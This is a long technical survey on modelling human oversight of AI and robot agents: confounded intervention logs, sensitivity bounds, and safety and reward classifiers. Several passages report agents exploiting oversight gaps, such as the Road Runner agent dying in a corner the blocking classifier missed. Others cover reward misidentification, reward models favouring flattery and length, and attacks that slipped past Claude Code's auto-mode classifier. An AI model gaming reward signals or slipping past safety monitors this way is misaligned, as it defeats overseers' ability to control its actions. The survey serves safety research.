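| Follow the physician | 25% | 15% |
| Do the opposite of the physician | 85% | 75% |

The physician does worse than a coin toss, but the decisions still carry information about mood and wealth. In simulations, a learning agent earned an average reward of 79 when it received the physician's intended treatment as an input and 50 when it didn't. The physician alone earned 19.

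Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy with access to the human's intention is never worse than the best policy without it. The two are equally good if the human's decision depends only on things the agent observes. They also conclude that human advice is indispensable whenever it carries information about the hidden state. This is a stronger claim than they prove, because extra information doesn't always change the best decision, as the study of radiologists found.

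For the warehouse, this means that an intervention model can't fully replace overseer A, however long the log.

Asking a person every time may be impractical, so the paper also considers agents that can ask only a limited share of the time. In the physician example, agents that could ask up to 10%, 50% and 90% of the time achieved about 11%, 46% and 88% of the possible improvement, respectively.

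### What an experiment can sample

The intention experiment measures what would have happened if people had not done what they were about to do, which many statisticians thought impossible to observe. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which other quantities of this kind an experimenter can sample. They assume that each case can go through a causal process only once. A patient who has taken a drug, for example, can't go back and not take it. Under this assumption, an experiment can sample a combination of quantities only if that never requires observing the same variable under two different conditions in the same case.

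An experiment can directly sample the overseer's intention and the outcome of ignoring it, because each case needs only one outcome. It cannot directly sample the share of successful takeovers that would have failed without the human, because each case would need two outcomes, one with the takeover and one without it. An analyst may still be able to calculate bounds on that share.

Software can be an exception to the assumption, because a blocked action can still go ahead in a copy of the environment.

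Raghavan and Bareinboim also consider experiments that change what a decision-maker perceives. In one example, auditors suspect that an automated system issues speeding tickets based partly on a car's colour. They randomly change the colour in the video, which changes the system's input but not how anyone drove. An engineer could similarly play recorded shouts at random over a remote supervisor's headset. If the shouts made the supervisor stop the robot more often, sound must influence the decision, and the only harm would be some unnecessary stops. The engineer would still need other evidence that real shouts accompany danger.

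Recording more than the intention can also help. In another example, a woman wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she feels like using, and on 70% if she picks one at random. If she takes her inclination into account when choosing a device, she succeeds on 75% of days, and on 80% if she also logs in on a random device to see which adverts appear before making her final choice.

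### Interventions that nobody can withhold

Ignoring interventions at random can be dangerous because overseers often intervene to prevent harm. In 400 moments like those in the warehouse, overseer A would want to stop the robot about 72 times. Ignoring a random half of these decisions would cause about nine collisions. Adding unwanted stops at random is much safer, but these stops would provide no information about danger, because a stopped robot doesn't hit anyone, whatever the overseer intended. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that their kind of randomisation isn't always feasible.

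A simulator removes the danger but, like the silent replay, it can't reveal a cue it leaves out. People may also be less careful if they know nobody can get hurt.

Some real tasks have low enough stakes for the full experiment. If a user pauses a shopping agent as it chooses toothpaste, the agent could occasionally put the toothpaste in the basket anyway. The outcome would be whether the user removes it before paying. Users would need to agree to this in advance, and the experiment would have to exclude payments and other irreversible steps.

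A short delay may be acceptable for a slow robot, since a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 30 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. If some stops took effect 0.3 seconds late, a separate sensor could measure whether anyone came close to the robot in that time. The analyst would compare these results with those from moments that looked the same to the robot but when the overseer did not want to stop it. This test would miss any danger that takes longer than 0.3 seconds to develop.

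Overseers might also change their behaviour once they notice the button doesn't always work. They could press it earlier, or call out a warning when the robot fails to stop. A warning would prevent some of the collisions the analyst expects after an ignored stop, which would make the overseer look less well informed.

### Comparing overseers and sites

Randomly assigning supervisors to shifts can provide some of the same evidence without overriding their decisions. Suppose supervisors A and B stop the robot equally often, but the collision rate when they let it drive on is 1.6% on A's shifts and 5.9% on B's. If O contained everything relevant to both the stops and the collisions, these rates would be equal, so the difference is evidence of a hidden cue.

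The comparison requires both overseers' shifts to be equally dangerous, which is why the rota should be random. The overseers must also affect collisions only through the stop button. If one of them reminds colleagues to stay out of the aisles, that person's shifts could have fewer collisions even if there is no hidden cue. If both overseers hear the shouts equally well, the rates will match even though both logs are confounded.

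Comparing different warehouses is harder because their layouts, floors and staff differ as well. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines logs from several environments to learn a policy for another. The method corrects for possible hidden confounding but doesn't test whether it exists. It uses instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by changing the decision, as a random rota would. It can also use proxies, which are recorded traces of the hidden cue.

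One site might supply a good instrument and another a good proxy, even if neither site's log is sufficient alone. But the analyst has to know which causal processes are the same at every site, and the logs can't fully confirm this.

### How strong a hidden cue would have to be

If there is no random variation to use, an analyst can still calculate how much a hidden cue of a given strength could change a result. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, measure strength by the odds of an action, meaning its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. They assume that knowing the cue multiplies or divides these odds by at most Λ. For an intervention, this means

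1/Λ ≤ odds(I = 1 | O, U) / odds(I = 1 | O) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, the hidden cue has no influence on the overseer.

In overseer A's log, the robot drives on in 82% of moments and 1.6% of those end in a collision. To estimate the rate with nobody supervising, an analyst has to give extra weight to the dangerous moments, because A stopped the robot at most of them. The limit on the odds also limits this extra weight. When collisions are this rare, and for the values of Λ below, the bounds are

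(0.82 + 0.18/Λ) × 1.6% ≤ unsupervised collision rate ≤ (0.82 + 0.18Λ) × 1.6%

| Λ | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| 41 | 1.3% | 13.1% |

The true rate is 5.9%, which falls within the bounds only if Λ is at least 16. The cue's actual strength is 41, because a shout raises A's odds of intervening from 0.22 to 9. An engineer who thought a Λ of 5 was cautious would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 3%.

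The right value of Λ can't be determined from the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest removing each recorded variable from the model in turn and measuring how much the odds change. If removing smoking status changes the odds of a medical treatment the most, by a factor of 3, a doctor might argue that no unrecorded variable is likely to matter more. This argument is much weaker for overseers, whose main reason for intervening may be missing from the log.

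Another option is to report the value of Λ at which a conclusion fails. If the warehouse requires a collision rate below 3%, the log supports unsupervised operation only for values of Λ up to about 5.9. The engineer can then ask the overseers whether anything they see or hear could affect their decisions more strongly than that.

### Long sequences of decisions

The bounds above apply to one decision, but an agent's log usually contains many in a row. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows how quickly the bias can grow. In its example, a hidden coin toss determines whether an episode ends well, and the actions have no effect. The decision-maker knows the result and favours one action if the episode will end well and the other if it won't.

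Suppose the decision-maker takes action 1 with probability 2/3 in good episodes and 1/3 in bad ones. Action 1 is then twice as common in good episodes for a single decision, and ten in a row are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. An analyst would find that 99.9% of episodes with such a run ended well and might conclude that the agent should always choose action 1, although 50% of episodes end well whatever the agent does.

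The problem is more manageable if the hidden cue affects only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated the treatment of sepsis, with a cue that affected only whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start. They measured the cue's strength by Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of a treatment could differ between two values of the cue. Their method could confirm, for values of Γ up to 5.6, that starting with antibiotics was better, while a simpler bound could do so only up to 1.75.

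The impossibility result for a single adviser's decision has a counterpart for sequences of decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs two environments, each with its own decision-maker, that produce exactly the same distribution of logs. But a new policy that can't see the hidden cue would earn total rewards that differ by 2εH between the two environments, where H is the number of steps and ε reflects the strength of the confounding. With ten steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the difference is 9.8 out of a possible 10 if ε is 0.49, and 1 if ε is 0.05.

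In these environments the hidden cue changes independently at every step, so the agent's history contains no clues to its current value. Kausik and colleagues show that a cue can be easier to deal with if it stays the same throughout an episode, as when a worn wheel affects a robot for a whole shift. Under further assumptions, an analyst can group episodes using the movements recorded in each, then estimate the value of a policy for each group.

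### Choosing how many past states to include

Bruns-Smith and Zhou extend their bounds to sequences by assuming that the hidden cue is memoryless, meaning that once the current observed state is known, the past provides no further information about the cue. A driver's passing distraction might fit this assumption, but a long-term illness probably wouldn't unless the recorded state reflected it closely.

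An analyst can check the assumption about the hidden cue indirectly, using the recorded states and actions. Under some technical conditions, including that different effects don't happen to cancel out, the cue is memoryless exactly when these records have the Markov property, meaning that earlier records don't help predict what comes next.

To check this, the analyst trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another that also receives the previous state and action. The gain from adding step k of the history is

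Δₖ = MSEₖ₋₁ − MSEₖ

where MSE is the average squared residual on data not used for training. The analyst repeats the comparison for longer histories and at each point in the episode. Resampling whole episodes gives confidence intervals that allow for the number of comparisons.

For example, suppose including one past step reduces the error from 0.150 to 0.138, with a confidence interval of 0.008 to 0.016 for the reduction. The analyst should include that step. If the interval for adding a second step is −0.001 to 0.002, the second step may not help, and it would reduce the remaining error by at most about 1.4%. Each extra step also makes comparable situations rarer in the log, so such a small reduction may not justify adding the step.

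The paper's procedure predicts the agent's next state, whereas the similar check for people supervising robot arms predicts the next intervention.

A log can pass this test and still be badly confounded. Overseer A's log would pass, because the shouts are independent of one another. Passing only suggests that the bounds for memoryless cues are appropriate. If the log fails and the analyst suspects a lasting hidden cue, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their bounds and recommend recording more variables or using a model that includes a hidden state.

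## A classifier that learned to block actions in Atari games

An intervention model can fail even when the overseer has no private information. In a 2017 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a classifier took over from a human overseer and blocked every catastrophe in two of three Atari games, but in the third the agent eventually found a way around it. The experiment is a useful control case because the overseer and the classifier both worked from the game screen, so a difference in what they could see can explain little of the failure.

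### What each of them could see

Two of the researchers acted as overseers and chose catastrophes that were easy to recognise. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means keeping away from a pursuing Coyote. A last-moment correction can prevent each of these, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games.

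The classifier received the agent's proposed action and one colour image, cropped and shrunk to 105 × 80 pixels. The overseers watched the game in motion, so they could see which way the Coyote was running, which a single image doesn't show. The classifier therefore had slightly less history than the overseers, a gap like the one in the models of people correcting robot arms.

The agent's observations differed from the classifier's input. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent received grey images of 42 × 42 pixels. Each image contained 1,764 numbers, compared with the classifier's 25,200, but the agent also had a memory of earlier frames. In Space Invaders, it received larger grey images.

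If the classifier succeeds, the colour screen is enough to predict the interventions, but the agent's input may not be. If Road Runner and the Coyote merge into one patch in the agent's smaller, grey image, the agent can't see that they are about to touch, even though the overseer and the classifier can. An analyst could test for this by training a second classifier on the agent's images and history and comparing the two classifiers on the same held-out frames.

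The study didn't include that comparison, but one result suggests the small images were good enough in Pong. When the researchers turned off learning in a trained agent and made it always choose its most probable action, it never tried to enter the forbidden zone.

### Handing over to the classifier

An overseer watched a new agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and blocked its catastrophic actions. The researchers trained the classifier on the overseer's decisions and chose a threshold score above which it would block an action. Missing a catastrophe was much worse than blocking a harmless action, so they started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn the game. The classifier then took over from the overseer for 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

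The scheme allows this handover once the classifier performs well on labelled data held out from training. The paper gives no held-out scores, but even a perfect score could not have ruled out a fairly high miss rate. The Pong data contained about 120 catastrophes. If a fifth of these had been held out, a classifier that caught all 24 could still have had a true miss rate as high as 12% (upper limit at 95% confidence).

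For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers also corrected the overseers' labels, partly by checking frames where the classifier disagreed with them, which are the frames with the largest residuals. Treating these disagreements as possible labeling mistakes is reasonable when everything relevant is on the screen. In the warehouse, the same procedure could remove the stops overseer A made because of a shout, since a reviewer looking at the images would see no reason for them.

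### Pong and Space Invaders

The Pong agent mastered the game without a catastrophe. The same classifier worked for agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That agent behaved very differently from the one the overseer had watched, but a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same whichever agent moves it.

The classifier had to stay in place permanently. Agents that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never completely stopped causing them, because they periodically forgot what the penalties had taught them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

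In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues noticed a gap in the data before the handover. The agent starts each game on the left, and once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier to avoid more penalties, so it rarely went under the other two. They estimated that an overseer would need 70 hours to collect enough examples under those barriers, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. The resulting classifier blocked every catastrophe.

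### How the Road Runner classifier failed

Agents often learn to die on purpose in Road Runner, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more points than on the second. An agent that finds a kind of death the classifier doesn't block can therefore score higher.

The first classifier seemed to work at first, apart from a few brief spikes in the death rate. After 16 million frames, about 800 times as many as in the classifier's training set, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The classifier still blocked the usual way of dying but not this one, presumably because the corner looked unlike its training examples.

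Unfamiliar states may not be the whole explanation. The researchers went back to the original 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels, and retrained the classifier:

| | Deaths per frame |
|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 |
| First classifier | 0.002 |
| Classifier retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 |

The repair added no frames from the later agent, so noise in the overseer's original labels was probably part of the problem. Retraining might also have closed the gap by chance, since two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes. Retraining on the uncorrected labels would have helped distinguish these explanations.

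Even the better rate of 0.0001 would mean about 1,600 deaths over another 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues published a short conference version in 2018 that covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it does not report the failure.

### Why held-out scores can mislead

A held-out score describes the situations in which the overseer watched the agent. Suppose catastrophic attempts fall into several types, where wₖ is the share of attempts of type k and mₖ is the share of those that the classifier misses. The overall miss rate is

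M = Σ wₖmₖ

As the agent learns, the shares wₖ change, so M can rise even if the classifier stays the same. For example, suppose a classifier misses every attempt in the corner and catches all others. If 0.1% of early attempts happen in the corner, the miss rate is 0.1%, and a held-out set of 24 attempts has about a 2% chance of including one. If the agent later makes 40% of its attempts there, the miss rate rises to 40%.

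Training pushes the agent towards whatever the classifier misses, because a blocked attempt brings a penalty while a successful one can earn points.

A better sensor wouldn't fix this failure, because the danger is visible in the frames from the corner. The failure therefore differs from hidden confounding, although both can produce a model that scores well on held-out data and performs poorly later.

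*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), a later study of such classifiers, found 100% recall on held-out data for three of four training-set sizes. It explains that this means the classifier never missed a bad action, but that is certain only for the actions in the test set.

### Labelling the states a later agent visits

A more direct check is to collect new human labels as the agent changes. An analyst saves a sample of screens and proposed actions from each stage of training, including actions the classifier allowed, and asks a person to label them without seeing the classifier's predictions. The person should also relabel some of the original frames. If the predictions match the new labels on early frames but not on later ones, the agent has probably moved to situations the classifier's training data didn't cover. If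 they match poorly on both, the problem may be the original labels, the classifier's input or the model.

Saunders and colleagues suggested further periods of human oversight for this reason, but didn't test them. In a later interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a full handover may be impossible in many domains if the agent meets new kinds of situations late in training. The person would have to keep watching or return whenever one came up.

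The main difficulty is cost, which Saunders and colleagues calculate as

labelling time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 catastrophic attempts took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophic attempt, so collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

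Checking a classifier takes less human time than training one. A person would have to label about 30,000 random frames and find no missed catastrophes to show with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one frame in 10,000. This would take 6.7 hours at the same labeling speed. In a game, the analyst can also find missed catastrophes by working backwards from each recorded death. Needless blocks are harder to find this way because, as with the college advisers, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention.

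Choosing frames more carefully can reduce the work. Frames unlike the training data are more promising than frames with scores just below the threshold, which would leave out the corner if the classifier scored it as clearly safe. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, a robot system that requests human help in states that are unfamiliar or seem risky, with thresholds set to fit a limit on human attention. The sample should still include some random frames in case the measure of unfamiliarity also fails.

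### Reward classifiers for robots

Many robots now learn with a classifier that judges from camera images whether they have completed a task. This classifier rewards success instead of blocking dangerous actions, but its errors can have the same effect. *ConRFT* (2025) warns that a robot might learn to hold its arm in a position that the classifier mistakes for success, because training takes the robot to states outside the classifier's data.

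Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that a classifier with 95% precision on recorded data can still make many mistakes once the robot starts learning. In their system, an operator corrects mistakes with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains whenever new corrections arrive. This is close to the check described above, except that the operator corrects only the mistakes they notice.

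*PAKT* (2026) instead freezes the classifier before the robot starts learning. The training set of about 4,500 images includes deliberate near misses, such as a part that is only partly inserted. These examples should prevent mistakes that the engineers can foresee, but nobody had foreseen the problem with the top corner in Road Runner.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured how a good overall score can hide the relevant errors. They tested Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, on a task in which a simulated arm must open the middle of several drawers. Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.85. However, its AUROC was only 0.54 when the failures were runs in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. These made up 17% of failures, and the other failures were easy to recognise, so they had little effect on the overall score:

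0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Training the arm to maximise Robometer's score raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. In a separate block-stacking task, the arm went from stacking the wrong block in 20% of runs to doing so in 69%.

The researchers propose a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels 120 to 512 runs from the initial policy, and the engineer compares the model's average scores for different outcomes. If wrong-drawer runs score higher than the average run, training will probably make them more common. In this case, those runs averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all runs. The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, and the researchers made the prediction before training in seven of them.

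This takes much less human time than labelling throughout training, but it covers only what the initial policy already does. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training can also create new behaviour. If the Road Runner agent had never visited the corner at the start of training, people would have had no examples from there to label.

### Safety classifiers for software agents

Classifiers that check the actions of software agents show a similar gap between test scores and results in use. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked language models to judge whether an agent's next action on a computer was safe and relevant. The best model judged 79.9% of 324 actions correctly, including all 49 from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 from tasks with added hazards, such as browsing history that the agent should have left alone. When it supervised an agent on 45 tasks with such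 hazards, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. The researchers had changed the tasks, whereas in Road Runner the agent changed, but in both cases the easier examples made the classifier look better than it was.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

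Like the Atari classifier, this one receives less information than the overseer does. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, partly to stop the agent from talking the classifier into approving something. The missing information doesn't seem to be the main problem, because adding it made the results worse. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

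Apollo Research, a safety company, later gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, then tested the improved version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how the classifier will handle what future agents do on their own.

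Fresh human labels can be unreliable too. When Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% rejected it, compared with 89% for a classifier. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who label saved states should therefore work in short sessions, and the sample should include some states known to be dangerous, to check that the labelers are paying attention.

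### Filters for unfamiliar states

Learned filters can still help when conditions change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies for managing simulated diabetes often became unsafe with new patients, even if they had met the safety limits in training. A filter that used a learned model of how patients respond to treatment restored much of the safety. The filter predicts the consequences of an action instead of imitating an overseer's decisions, which may help it work with new patients.

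Another approach is to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a filter that does this. In a simulated driving task, the filter stayed reliable with small training sets and a weak failure classifier, while a version without this rule did not. Such a filter might have kept the Road Runner agent out of the corner, but it would also have blocked safe parts of the game that the agent hadn't yet visited.

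## Spurious features in learned imitation and cost models

When a driving model receives more information, it can get better at predicting a human driver but worse at driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced this problem with the example of a car that learns to brake whenever its dashboard brake light is on.

Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds while a camera takes ten pictures a second. The brake light comes on just after the driver brakes, so it is on in about 29 of the 30 pictures, and a model that brakes only when the light is on will match the driver in almost all of them. When the model drives, it will never start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

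Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. The model treats something that accompanies a person's action as a reason for it.

### Better predictions, worse driving

The 2019 experiments used five simple tasks: two simulated physical systems and three Atari games. A trained program acted as the expert. One learner received the ordinary observations, and another also received the expert's previous action, which the researchers printed as a small number on the screen in the games. Both learners predicted held-out actions with almost no error, but the one that saw the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well, and on some tasks it never did. In Pong, it scored lower even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

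The same pattern appears in an earlier driving study in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint:

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out drives (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance score | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

An analyst who chose between these models by their prediction scores would pick the worse driver.

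To find out which inputs the expert uses, the researchers treat every subset of inputs as a candidate explanation. Three inputs give 2³ = 8 subsets, and the 30 numbers that summarise a Pong screen give about a billion. Training a separate policy for each subset would be impossible, so they train one network with random inputs hidden and an extra input that marks which ones are hidden. The network can then act as the policy for any subset.

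One way to choose between the subsets is to have the agent play episodes with some inputs hidden and use a linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the total reward. Later episodes favour the inputs that seem to help. On the two physical tasks, this identified the correct causes within tens of episodes. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. This didn't work on the Atari games, but it helped on the physical tasks, with far fewer questions than a standard method that keeps asking the expert to label new states.

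Engineers can usually test a model of an overseer more safely by asking the overseer questions than by having the agent act. For example, they could show the overseer the same scene with the brake light on and with it off, and ask whether the overseer would step in each time.

The recorded data alone were not enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions. Standard methods for finding causes in such data check whether an input still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In one of the physical tasks, a car had to climb out of a valley. The two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.65. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so these methods would have rejected all three inputs. The real causes were the car's current position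 and speed, which follow exactly from its position, speed and action a moment earlier and so add no information once those are known.

### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) identifies a common form of causal confusion. A driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A model that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame of this recording, but when it controls the car, it never sets off.

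A model can copy its previous action even when that action isn't an input, because it can often work it out from two consecutive observations. To detect copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. On six simulated robots, this network's error was 3 to 39 times lower for the imitators than for the experts they had learned from. The imitators therefore repeated themselves much more than the experts did, and some never moved from their starting position.

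The remedy was a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation while the imitator is trained to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. On a one-legged hopping robot, this method increased the error in predicting the expert's actions about tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the imitator could keep raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

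Removing the history would have been a worse solution, because the history contains information the policy needs as well as a shortcut. On most of the robots, ordinary imitators given two observations did better than those given one.

Intervention models can use the same shortcut. If a takeover lasts 50 steps, a model that predicts "same as the last step" is wrong only when the takeover starts and when it ends. Scoring only the moments when the agent is in control, as with the robot arms, removes most of the benefit of copying.

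### Reward models that pass their tests

A reward model is a cost model with the sign reversed, so a high score means good behaviour. Engineers often train one on comparisons, in which a person sees two attempts at a task and chooses the better one. If r(A) and r(B) are the model's total scores for the two attempts, it predicts that the person will prefer B with probability

P(B preferred) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

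An agent then learns to maximise r. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well this works in simulations with a known true reward. They generated attempts of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of attempts. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from other attempts.

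| | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The researchers call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces poor behaviour.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect on the test pairs because their speeds were modest. But a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score at a speed of 1 and 5 at a speed of 50, and the agent was free to spin as fast as it could.

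The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Almost all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, where getting closer always reduces the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. If 10 centimetres in front counts as +10, then 10 centimetres behind counts as −10, and the model had learned that lower was better. Signed distance was a real reason for the preferences, but the model had learned the wrong relationship between the two, so removing irrelevant inputs couldn't fix the problem, although it had helped the reaching arm a great deal.

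When a simulated person mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, the model trained on those labels had test accuracy at least as high as one trained on perfect labels, but the resulting policy was much worse. Overseer noise can therefore do harm that doesn't show up in a prediction score.

This failure doesn't always occur. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the model trained on the most data correctly scored a good policy above the one the agent had learned, so the agent's poor performance came from the reinforcement learning.

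### Length, lists and flattery

Developers use similar reward models to train chatbots. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) measured how five features of an answer affect these models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or excessive agreement, and vagueness.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and made two versions of an answer to each, differing mainly in that feature. Three people chose between the versions, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature (skew) and how often its choice differed from the human majority (miscalibration).

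On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, and the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across the pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

A reward model's skew toward a feature is hard to interpret without comparing it to human preferences. The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. Even when the rates match, a model and the human majority can disagree on individual pairs. If each preferred the flattering answer half the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on 50% of pairs.

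Some of the 39.4% must be noise in the human votes. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing what most people would choose, the majority vote of three people would match that choice 78% of the time, and even a perfect model would disagree with the vote on 22% of pairs. It is harder to explain the opposite signs of the two correlations by noise.

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. These mild preferences may partly reflect better content in the answers with lists or jargon.

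The researchers tried to weaken the link by adding jargon, vagueness or another feature to answers that people had rejected, and retraining the models to keep rejecting them. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did before retraining.

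Newer models have a similar problem with length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading reward models whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers now penalise them, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models in the study also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

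### Removing or shuffling a feature

An analyst can apply the same kinds of probe to a model of interventions. They can shuffle a feature's values between moments in the log and rescore the same trained model, or remove the feature and train a new model.

If shuffling a feature lowers the model's score, the model uses that feature, which may be spurious or a genuine reason for the interventions. It suggests the feature is spurious if a model without it predicts recorded decisions less well but works better in use, like the driving model without past positions. If shuffling has no effect, the model either ignores the feature or gets the same information from other features.

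A model can split weight between correlated features. Suppose the yellow pallet in the warehouse always arrives with a yellow trolley, and the intervention model gives each half the weight. Shuffling either the pallets or the trolleys alone raises the mean squared error by 0.017, while shuffling them as a pair raises it by 0.070. Retraining without pallets changes nothing, because the new model uses the trolleys. Analysts should therefore shuffle closely related features together.

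When a feature always accompanies the real reason for an intervention, shuffling cannot show which of the two the overseer cares about. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. The analyst needs some cases in which the feature and the reason occur separately, such as CoinRun levels with the coin on the left.

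A feature such as doubt isn't a separate input that an analyst can delete. Fein and colleagues instead average a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones. The difference gives a direction p of length 1, and they remove that direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Removing directions associated with stated confidence raised the correlation between the model's preferred confidence and whether the answer was correct from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the directions must have carried useful information. Agreement with the user was even harder to remove. The researchers couldn't reduce the models' preference for agreeing with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

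### Changing a feature while the reason stays the same

A more direct test is to edit one feature and leave the real reason unchanged, for example by adding a pallet to a picture of an empty aisle. The analyst compares the model's predictions for the two versions and asks an overseer to judge both. If only the model's prediction changes, the model relies on a spurious feature. If the overseer's judgment changes too, the feature is also a reason for the overseer. If the model's prediction stays the same, the model probably doesn't rely on the feature in scenes like these, though it might in others.

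One objection is that altered inputs are themselves unusual, and the model may be reacting to that rather than to the altered feature. A pasted pallet may have odd edges, and shuffling can produce a car that accelerates with its brake light on. Rewritten text has the same problem, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that its model-written edits only approximate a change to a single feature.

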